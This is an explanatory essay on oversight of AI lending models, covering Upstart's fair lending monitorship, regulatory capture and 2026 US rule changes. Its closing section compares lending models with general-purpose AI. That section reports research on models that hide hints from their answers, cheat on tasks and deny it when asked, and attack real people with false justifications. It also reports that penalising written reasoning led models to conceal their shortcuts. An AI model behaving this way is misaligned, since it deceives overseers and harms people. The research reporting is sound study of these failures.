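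The monitor deliberately did not adjust these comparisons for credit history, because an ordinary credit measure can itself cause a gap that another measure would avoid. A low ratio therefore justifies investigation but does not prove that a lender broke the law. In a statement reported in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

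The monitor also looked for close proxies, meaning inputs that help predict repayment solely or largely because they stand in for a protected trait. It found no evidence that any input worked this way for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs that measure length of time did predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, as one would expect. Upstart agreed to cap more of these. A cap might, for example, treat every account older than ten years as ten years old.

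This test examined inputs one at a time. A machine-learning model can combine two harmless inputs into a proxy, and the monitor had no way to check for that, so the result is only mildly reassuring. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), an Upstart executive claimed more than the evidence supported. He said the monitor had confirmed that the model produced no price differences and used no inputs that "implicate race, national origin, sex, or age". The monitor had found some price differences, all below its threshold.

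### The search for a better model

Under the disparate impact doctrine, a lender may be breaking the law if it keeps using a model when a less discriminatory alternative would meet its business needs about as well. To look for such an alternative, the monitor retrained Upstart's model on many combinations of Upstart's own inputs. The monitor ruled out any version that created a serious new gap for another group.

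The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), compares two of the candidates with the original. Both raised approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants.

| Change from the original model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error, in points on Upstart's own measure | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

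Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but the monitor thought it lost too much accuracy and preferred Model 2. The profit figures probably make both candidates look worse than they are. The calculation treats the original model as exactly right about every applicant and counts any disagreement with it as the new model's mistake.

Lending to more people can also hurt those who can't repay. Model 2 predicted default as well as the original did at every level of risk. Its extra error seems to have come mainly from predicting early repayment, which matters a great deal to investors but isn't a sign that a borrower is in trouble.

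By the time the monitor finished this work, Upstart had replaced the model. The monitor could no longer sensibly recommend Model 2, so it asked Upstart to run the same kind of search on later models.

Something similar happened that year with Upstart's federal regulator, the CFPB, which had given the company a no-action letter protecting it from fair lending charges over its model. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020) lists the conditions, which included regular technical documentation and advance notice of significant changes. In April 2022 Upstart told the bureau that it planned to add many variables. According to the CFPB, the bureau needed time to review them, and Upstart responded by asking it to end the letter. The bureau agreed, and Upstart could then change its model without waiting for a review.

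Upstart had ordinary business reasons to update its model, so neither episode proves that it was trying to avoid scrutiny. But if a reviewer takes longer to study a model than the company takes to replace it, the findings will always describe a model the company no longer uses.

### The dispute over accuracy

The monitor and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose before it stops meeting the company's needs. Suppose the original model's error on five sets of borrowers is 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 points, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each.

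The monitor's method starts with the uncertainty in the original model's average. In this example the average is 1,000 with a standard error of about 7, so another five sets would probably give an average between 993 and 1,007. The alternative's average of 1,005 falls inside that range. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted this range of results when it adopted the original model, so it had little reason to object to an alternative that would probably perform within it.

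Upstart compared the two models on the same borrowers. In this comparison, the alternative was less accurate on all five sets.

Both calculations are correct. Upstart's shows that the difference is real, and the monitor's is meant to show that it may be too small to matter. To support this, the monitor compared a simplified version of Upstart's model with an alternative. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on borrowers from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans made in early 2019. This is encouraging, but the monitor had used data from both periods to choose the alternative's inputs, so the later loans were not a fully independent test.

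The monitor's standard would also disqualify more alternatives as testing increased, even if the models and the business stayed the same. With five sets of borrowers, the real model's range was 10 points either side of its average, but with fifteen sets it would have been closer to 5. Upstart normally adopted a new model only if it was at least 1 point better, which suggests that a difference of 4.8 points mattered to the company.

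A worse problem with Upstart's position is that if a fairer model must be just as accurate, a lender may search diligently before every update and almost never find one it has to use. A lender builds its model to minimize one particular error, so almost any fairer model will score slightly worse on that error. The monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), warned that under such a rule elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". It said that some lenders accept larger losses of accuracy than the monitor had asked of Upstart. Upstart replied that its business depends on outside investors who are very sensitive to accuracy.

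The monitorship ended in March 2024 with this question unresolved. Upstart had adopted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold and a search for alternatives whenever a serious gap appears. It had also developed a search method it considered more effective but, citing the cost, planned to use it for approval gaps only when a group's ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not verify the company's claim that its own approach could substantially reduce gaps. Upstart also proposed a separate program offering lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, chosen by neighborhood, but the monitor and the two groups declined to endorse it.

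### Who decides how much accuracy to give up

The monitor found a gap in approvals and a model that would probably have narrowed it at a modest cost. But it lacked a settled value of λ and the power to impose it, both of which the regulator in the economists' model has from the start. No court had ruled on a closely comparable case, so the monitor could only estimate what a judge might require. Its legal argument relied partly on the official commentary to Regulation B. The CFPB has since removed disparate impact from that regulation, which probably makes a lender less worried about being sued.

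The same dispute would have arisen in the credit-bureau test. Blattner and colleagues describe complex models with a summary as better for both sides, but this is true only compared with simple models. The targeted summary raised the lender's error by about 10 percent compared with no restriction, so a lender entitled to insist on equal accuracy would have rejected it.

A future agreement could set the acceptable loss before anyone runs the search. It would be better to state the limit in money than in statistical uncertainty, because a lender's need for profit doesn't depend on how many test sets the auditor uses. For example, the lender might agree to adopt the fairest model that lowers its investors' expected profit by no more than 2 percent. Neither side would know in advance which models would qualify, so both would have a reason to choose a sensible figure.

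The agreement could also require the lender to complete the search before using a new model, and the auditor to check the result. Upstart already tests each update for disparate impact, so this should add fairly little work, though it might delay some releases. A lender in a hurry would press for exceptions, and the auditor would have to refuse them even when the lender was paying for the audit, as Upstart was.

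## How regulators and auditors come to depend on the firms they oversee

An auditor who refuses a request from the lender paying for the audit may lose next year's contract. Regulators face a milder version of the same pressure. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gets most of its budget from fees on those banks, and a bank that dislikes its examiners can apply for a state charter instead. Regulatory capture shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it governs. Bribery is its crudest form, but most of the influence researchers study is legal, and some of it requires no bad intentions.

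### Who bothers to lobby

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries want and politicians can supply. He wrote that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026).

Regulators come to depend on the firms they oversee because an industry has more reason to take part in rulemaking than its customers do. Suppose a rule would ban a $5 annual fee paid by ten million borrowers and split evenly among five lenders. Each borrower would gain $5 a year, which is hardly worth an hour of reading about the proposal. Each lender would lose $10 million a year and will hire lawyers. Stigler looked for this pattern in the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks,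 and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

Stigler expected industries to ask for rules that keep competitors out. A costly audit requirement could have this effect in AI lending. An audit that costs $2 million a year adds $2 to each loan for a lender that makes a million loans, but $200 for a newcomer that makes 10,000. Large lenders might therefore support the requirement even though it raises their own costs.

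### The price of silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature that relies on an agency to find out a firm's costs. The agency sometimes finds proof of what they are. It can't invent proof, but it can hide what it finds, and the firm can reward it for doing so.

Suppose a city caps the fee on a payday loan. Each loan costs the lender either $12 or $20 to make. The city doesn't know which and wants the lender to stay open in either case, so it sets the cap at $20. If the cost is $12, the lender earns an extra $8 per loan, or $8 million a year on a million loans. An inspector finds records that prove the cost is $12. If she reports them, the city will lower the cap to $12, so her silence is worth up to $8 million a year to the lender.

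If public data had already shown that a loan costs either $18 or $20, the lender could gain at most $2 per loan by hiding the true cost, so it would pay an inspector at most $2 million for silence. The more a lender knows that the public doesn't, the more it will pay to keep an inspector quiet. An inspector can hide much more about a model with hundreds of inputs than about a table of points that anyone can read.

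The lender is more likely to offer the examiner a future job than cash, and $8 million spent that way might be worth only $2 million to her. The city could then get her to report truthfully by offering a reward of a little over $2 million, which is less than borrowers would save. Agencies don't pay examiners on this scale, although the Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of large penalties. Laffont and Tirole's other remedy is to reduce how much the firm gains from the examiner's silence. If the city set the cap at $17, her silence would be worth at most $5 million to the lender, but the lender would close if its true cost were $20.

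### Whose facts the agency uses

A regulator can also rely on an industry because nobody else has the facts. If an agency wants to know how much profit lenders would lose by switching to fairer models, it has to ask lenders. Their answer may be accurate, but the agency has little to check it against.

Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how the volume of information can have a similar effect. A US agency that proposes a rule must generally invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency overlooks something important. Companies can submit as much as they like, so they have good reason to send thousands of technical pages, which take up the agency's time and drive away groups with too few staff to answer them.

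*Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examines 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Industry filed about 81 percent of the comments, and public interest groups about 4 percent. These figures measure participation rather than influence. AI lenders can overload a regulator without writing to it. Upstart, for example, planned to add variables faster than the CFPB could review them.

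### Careers and a shared outlook

An examiner who hopes to work for a bank one day may go easy on it, or she may be stricter than she needs to be, because banks pay well for people who know and have enforced difficult rules. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of US bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs in periods of intense enforcement. This is hard to explain if banks mainly reward leniency, and Lucca, Seru and Trebbi think banks were hiring expertise. The data describe overall flows, so some individual regulators may still have gone easy on a bank in return for a job.

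In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) describes how bankers can influence regulators without rewarding them. Regulators may adopt bankers' views because they identify with bankers, look up to them, or see them every day. An examiner who has spent years reading lenders' documents may come to see any loss of accuracy in a lending model as unacceptable.

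She might also be right about that. It is very hard to tell from the outside whether a regulator has absorbed an industry's outlook or weighed the evidence and agreed with it.

### Carpenter and Moss's test

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people allege capture too readily. A policy that pleases lenders may also be good policy, or what voters chose. Their test requires anyone who alleges capture to first state what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could refute. They must then show that policy shifted away from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively to bring it about.

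Carpenter also describes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry works to weaken its regulation instead of using it against rivals. This kind is more relevant to US lending in 2026. But a weaker rule alone does not prove corrosive capture, because the old rule may have done more harm than good.

### Two examiners at the same bank

The test is hard to meet partly because nobody knows how strict an independent regulator would have been. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, partly avoids this problem by comparing federal and state examiners, who take turns at many US state-chartered banks on a schedule the banks don't choose. Both apply the same rules and rate a bank's financial health on the same scale from 1 to 5. If one group gives the same banks worse ratings, the banks are probably not the reason.

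Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. Where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid, so the leniency seems to have been costly.

The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were seeking jobs at banks. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and to some extent they had fewer resources. A state official who spares a struggling bank may be trying to protect local jobs. The study therefore meets the part of Carpenter and Moss's test that concerns a harmful shift, but it offers no evidence that banks caused the leniency. It also covers only banks' financial health, not how they treat applicants.

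### Auditors whom the firm pays

Before 2008, banks that turned mortgages into bonds chose which agencies would rate the bonds and paid the agencies' fees. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 percent of them.

Those figures do not prove that the fees were to blame, because many people who earned no such fees also failed to foresee the housing crash. An earlier change in who paid for ratings is better evidence. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds between those two dates.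 After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The strongest evidence on how to fix this comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. Under the usual arrangement, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks put the share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

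For a random half of the plants, the researchers changed how the audits worked:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- A common fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

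The trial tested these changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The plants also had reason to think the regulator might punish serious violations, and honest audits would probably have changed much less if nobody had been willing to act on them.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Before then, a lender could break the regulation without intending to discriminate. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is illegal only if it serves as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender intends to help or harm people because of that trait. A lender that finds a large approval gap and a fairer model that works just as well can keep its old model without breaking Regulation B.

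The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) relies mainly on the wording of the statute. ECOA forbids lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits their purpose. The CFPB finds no such text in ECOA. It notes that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the 1977 version of the regulation, relied only on congressional committee reports. It also worries that fear of liability could lead lenders to take race into account or discourage them from trying new methods.

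Opponents replied that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" when it first recognized disparate impact in employment law. They also pointed out that courts setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider whether the violation was intentional, which would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. According to comments the CFPB summarizes, one federal appeals court has held that ECOA covers disparate impact and two others have assumed it does. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, and the CFPB's reading is at least a serious legal argument.

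Much of the law remains in force. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists adverse action notices among the parts of the regulation that did not change. Disparate impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, and under some state laws for other loans. The article also describes a pending lawsuit that asks a federal court to strike down the rule. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart.

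For an unsecured loan like Teresa's, the remaining protection against unintended discrimination depends heavily on where she lives. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, said in a March statement that it had already stopped using disparate impact in its fair lending analysis in 2025 (FDIC, 2026). It had also begun to examine small banks less often for compliance with consumer law.

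### New guidance on lending models

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still recommends testing models before use and having independent experts challenge them, but supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance. They can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Cross River and FinWise, two of the banks that lend through Upstart, are much smaller.

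The guidance covers conventional AI lending models but not generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that these are new and changing quickly, and that the three agencies plan to ask for public input on them. The same bulletin cancels the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models. The agencies cite their supervisory experience, advances in technology and "industry feedback" as reasons for the overhaul.

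The agencies define model risk by its "adverse financial consequences". A model that wrongly refuses creditworthy people can be low-risk by this definition if it makes money for the bank. The agencies also acknowledge that a bank may not get the code or data behind a model it buys. An examiner may then have to rely on the bank's account of the model, which is itself based on what the platform told the bank.

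Some bankers wanted more guidance than they got. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving banks to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Harker (2026) is less worried and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some suitable tools.

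### The OCC's AI framework and its critics

In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework as support for examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes its six topics, from the purpose of a system to evidence that its controls work. The framework covers credit decisions, and under it examiners should look harder at uses with serious consequences, even if the technology is simple. But it places no new duties on banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

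Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected on November 23 to the OCC's AI guidance for banks. Its main complaint, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), is that the guidance does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. This leaves banks to judge for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The group also complained that the guidance omits bank boards' responsibility for AI risks and is inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk.

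These objections are partly right. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework mentions boards, but only says that a bank "may" involve them. The framework also lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider, and acknowledges that complex AI can make an outcome harder to explain. The charge of inconsistency seems fair, because the framework says examiners should not require a separate limit on how much AI risk a bank will accept, yet suggests that a board may set one. ECOA requires clear reasons whatever the framework contains, but it remains unclear whether examiners will check that those reasons are true.

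Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* that Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, is limiting how many days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee. Shorter visits could weaken the personal ties that worry Kwak, but they will probably make examiners rely more on the documents that banks prepare for them.

### Capture or elected policy

The table applies Carpenter and Moss's test to the three measures.

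| Measure | Evidence that the industry sought it | Shift towards the industry | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B rule | Many industry commenters supported it | Clear | Disputed, with no outcome data yet |
| Model-risk guidance | The agencies cite industry feedback | Clear | Unknown |
| OCC's AI framework | None in the public documents | Slight, if any | Disputed |

The test also requires evidence that the industry caused the shift, and that evidence is weak for Regulation B. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) traces the rule to an executive order of April 2025, in which President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate impact as far as the law allows. The order covers every area of federal policy, including many in which lenders have no stake. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.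 The number of comments did not decide the outcome, so Wagner's account doesn't fit this rule very well.

Two details count against capture. One industry commenter asked the CFPB to delete the old language on disparate impact without adding a statement that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, but the CFPB added the statement. The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. An agency that simply wanted to please lenders would have had little reason to take this option away from them. The restriction is what we would expect from a general policy against considering race.

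Capture is still possible, because lenders could have lobbied the White House before the order or shaped the proposal before the CFPB published it. Researchers could look for this by comparing the rule with the roughly 35 letters the CFPB received when it asked about the same subject in 2020, and with records of meetings before November 2025. If the rule repeats lenders' earlier requests in detail, including some unrelated to the president's order, the case for capture would be much stronger.

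On the current evidence, an elected government's policy explains the Regulation B rule better than capture does. The explanation for the model-risk guidance is less clear. The agencies acknowledge the industry's influence, but nobody has shown that the old guidance was worth its cost to banks. The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. Making an agency more independent could help against capture, but if voters chose the policy, it would take the decision away from them. Opponents of an elected government's policy have to persuade voters, go to court, or turn to the states.

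Capture theory can also support the administration's approach. Dickinson argues that rules written for a new technology tend to favor its largest companies, and prefers to rely on general law, such as the law against fraud. This is a reasonable warning about costly AI audits but a weaker argument against disparate impact, which applied to every lender for decades before anyone used AI to make loans.

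### Predictions for explanation duties

An industry that wants to hide something will find a duty to explain its decisions harder to neutralize than inspections. A lender may be able to win over one examiner, but it can't win over every applicant it refuses, and under ECOA applicants can sue without a regulator's help. Lenders can therefore be expected to put more effort into keeping notices vague than into abolishing them. Consistent with this, the CFPB has since 2025 kept the duty to give reasons but withdrawn its circular on how specific they must be. It withdrew dozens of unrelated documents at the same time, though, so the circular's withdrawal is weak evidence of lenders' influence.

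If regulators can't run a lender's model themselves, they will probably come to accept whatever reasons the lender's software produces for refusing credit. A regulator could test this by telling a random half of lenders that it will rerun their models on some refused applications and compare the results with the reasons in the notices sent to applicants. If the notices are no more accurate in that half, either they were already accurate or lenders don't take the threat seriously, and the size of the errors would show which.

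### Predictions for audits

When lenders choose and pay their own auditors, reported approval ratios should cluster just above the threshold that triggers further work, much as the Gujarat readings clustered just below the legal limit. If the threshold were 0.90, auditors would report many ratios of 0.91 and very few of 0.89. Clustering alone would not prove dishonesty, because a lender might have adjusted its model until its true ratio passed. A second auditor could check by recalculating the ratio from the same data, which would give 0.91 again if the first report was honest.

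A version of the Gujarat scheme for lenders would need a list of qualified auditors and a fund that all lenders pay into. The regulator would assign auditors at random and have someone else repeat one audit in ten. An auditor who does ten audits a year would have about a 65 percent chance of having at least one of them repeated. Charging lenders by the number of loans they make would keep the cost from shutting out new lenders.

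Randomly assigning auditors would work best for questions that have a right answer, such as what an approval ratio is or whether the reasons in a notice match the model. It would help less with questions of judgment, such as how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. Upstart and its monitor accepted the same numbers but still disagreed about that tradeoff. There may also be too few people who can audit a complex model. If most of them hope to work for lenders later, paying them from a common fund will not remove their reason to be lenient.

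The examiner study suggests having two authorities review the same lender in turn. Its results imply that state and federal officials will often disagree, so a good report from one should count for less than matching reports from both. Comparing their reports would work only if both looked for the same thing. At present, a state that enforces its own disparate impact law looks for something federal examiners have stopped measuring.

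Researchers can use the change to Regulation B to test whether the threat of liability kept lenders careful. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, while lenders that make only personal loans now face such claims mainly in states whose own laws allow them. If liability mattered, personal-loan lenders in states without such laws should cut back most on searching for fairer models, and approval gaps there should slowly widen. If nothing changes, lenders were probably testing for other reasons, or the tests were achieving little. Researchers will need testing records from before and after July 2026, but lenders that stop testing won't have any for the later period.

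## How general-purpose AI differs from a lending model

A lending model only estimates an applicant's risk from facts about them, and a lender acts on that estimate. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can be used for many tasks. The same model may write software for a bank and comfort a grieving user. The company that builds such a model is its developer, and a company that uses it on or for people is a deployer. Evidence from consumer credit is a good guide to these companies only where general-purpose AI shares the features of lending models that made explanations and audits succeed or fail.

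| Feature | Lending model | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A decision about one person, and a price | Text, code or actions on almost any subject |
| Evidence of mistakes | Repayment, for approved borrowers only | Many kinds of harm, with no common measure |
| Responsibility | The lender owes the applicant reasons | Developer, deployer and user all contribute |
| Account of a result | A second program estimates the reasons | The model can write its own |
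| Leaving | Hard for people with few other offers | Easy for casual users, hard for some others |
| Outside testing | Nearly impossible for applicants | Anyone can query a public model repeatedly |

### From one decision to open-ended output

When a bank refuses Teresa a loan, nobody disputes what happened. She is entitled to reasons, and an auditor can count the refusal with thousands of other decisions to work out an approval rate. Suppose she then asks a chatbot how to improve her credit, and it gives her a page of sound advice with one bad suggestion, to close her only card. If she closes it, she could eventually have no credit score. A law that requires reasons for refusals does not apply, because nobody refused her anything.

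An auditor of a chatbot has to choose which questions to ask and decide whether each answer is good. A good result on 1,000 questions about credit is weak evidence of how the model handles questions about medicine. Even an auditor who knows what kind of problem to look for has to guess which of many tasks it will appear in.

General-purpose AI models increasingly act as well as write. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which a single AI agent can combine. If Teresa asks an agent to find a cheaper loan, it might predict that a lender will accept her, recommend the loan, choose it over two others and sign the agreement. She can ignore a recommendation based on a wrong prediction, but the error could cost her a lot if the agent has already signed.

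The book proposes recording each case from the source data to the action and its effects, including each time one agent hands work to another. The result would be something like a loan file for an AI agent, though companies would have to record far more events.

### Harms without a common measure

Lenders find out whether they were right about the people they approved by seeing whether they repay. They don't directly learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so a lender might never discover from its own records that its model wrongly rejects dental assistants. Still, lenders and auditors have the same repayment figures to argue about, as Upstart and its monitor did.

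General-purpose AI has no such measure. Suppose a developer compares two versions of an assistant across a million conversations. Version A gives 30 dangerous medical answers and needlessly refuses 200 harmless requests. Version B gives 50 dangerous answers and refuses 100 harmless requests. Version A is better if a dangerous answer is more than five times as bad as a needless refusal. Otherwise, version B is at least as good. The data cannot determine how much worse a dangerous answer is, so the developer can pick a weight that favors the version it already prefers.

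Some harms also go largely uncounted. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched developers' technical documents from 2022 to 2025 and papers from leading AI conferences to see which risks they covered. Both covered problems such as factual errors and hate speech much more than the effects of AI assistants on users' thinking and mental health. Only 10 of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025 covered these effects. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of a skill through leaving it to AI. A keyword search of titles and abstracts will have missed some papers, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

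Suggested reasons for the neglect include weak commercial incentives and the difficulty of identifying harms that develop over many conversations. Unlike a lender that hides a known approval gap, an AI developer may have no figure for deskilling. In that case, a duty to disclose one would achieve little unless the developer was also required to measure it.

### Who has to answer

US law makes the lender responsible for giving Teresa reasons, no matter how many other companies contributed to the decision to refuse her. When a chatbot harms someone, responsibility is often less clear. Suppose the dental clinic where Teresa works puts a chatbot on its website, and the chatbot tells a patient to take too much of a painkiller. The developer can blame the clinic, which instructed the model to answer every question. The clinic can blame the model, which it cannot inspect. Both can blame the patient,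 who didn't mention that she was already taking something similar.

Each of them also holds a different part of the evidence. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, the clinic has its instructions and perhaps a log of the conversation, and only the patient knows what she took. A regulator would find this harder to reconstruct than a loan refusal, most of which it can piece together from the files of the lender and its suppliers, which have contracts with one another and a shared interest in keeping records.

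The law could follow credit regulation and make one company answerable to the person affected. The deployer, such as a clinic, is the natural choice because the patient knows who it is, but a small clinic has little power to get an explanation from a large developer. A rule like India's, which makes lenders liable for the operators of their loan apps, would give clinics a reason to choose developers carefully. For such a rule to be fair, developers would probably also have to give deployers the information they need to answer patients.

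### A system that writes its own account

Lenders have to estimate afterwards why a conventional model made a decision, using Shapley values for example, but many recent language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Researchers call this a chain of thought. It is detailed, easy to produce and in ordinary language, but it helps with accountability only if it reflects what led to the answer.

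*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when everything in the question that affects the answer does so through the written steps, and unfaithful when some of it affects the answer directly. Researchers often test for this by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches from C to B, but its written reasoning barely changes and never mentions the professor, the hint must have affected the answer in a way that the reasoning does not show.

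*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers in which 12 reasoning models had followed a hint. In 55.4 percent of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8 percent it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint about a third of the time, while an auditor who could also read the reasoning would have learned of it almost nine times in ten. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an even wider split in some models, which acknowledged hints in their reasoning over 90 percent of the time but almost never in their answers. A developer that shows users only the answer may therefore be withholding the more honest account.

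These tests may also make models look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model that leaves out a hint may be giving an incomplete account rather than a false one. When models reasoned through the same question several times, the chance that at least one attempt mentioned a professor's opinion rose greatly, which suggests that the opinion had influenced the other attempts too. Extra attempts helped much less with hints hidden in a question's metadata. The study's automated judge also detected only 31 percent of the mentions it should have found, so some apparent omissions were measurement errors.

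For someone who has been refused a loan, an incomplete explanation can be as bad as a false one. A US refusal notice must give the principal reasons for the decision. In these tests the hint often decided the answer, and in those cases an explanation that omitted the hint would leave out a principal reason.

A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. If a hint is encoded, for example, a model that can't decode it in one step has to do so in writing, where a monitor can read it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on eleven models. The models also tended to write out their use of hints they could have decoded silently, unless told to conceal it. The researchers can't fully explain this but suspect training has made it a habit.

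That is encouraging for difficult tasks, but a model may not need written steps to judge a loan application with twenty facts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and others in which models kept generating text long after they had reached an answer. In such cases the later text is a justification, and a bank that copied it into a refusal notice could give the wrong reasons.

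Asking a model afterwards what it did is even less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

A model can also give a bad justification for something harmful. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated reruns the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. An investigator who accepted the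 written justification would have mistaken a serious failure for a misunderstanding.

### What happens when developers penalize the reasoning

If a model writes that it plans to cheat, its developer may be tempted to train it not to write such things. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence of what can go wrong, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The report describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without doing the task properly) also affected the model's written reasoning.

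During training, words about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that the number rose in line with the signs. It would have left 112 unmentioned at first and about 459 of 1,260 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who tracked only the words would have reported a large improvement.

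Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change. The size of the effect could be quite different in larger models.

A credit regulator could make the same mistake. If it fined lenders whose notices mentioned an applicant's occupation, but never checked whether their models used occupation, lenders could stop mentioning it while still using it. The regulator would do better to test the models and penalize lenders whose models use occupation.

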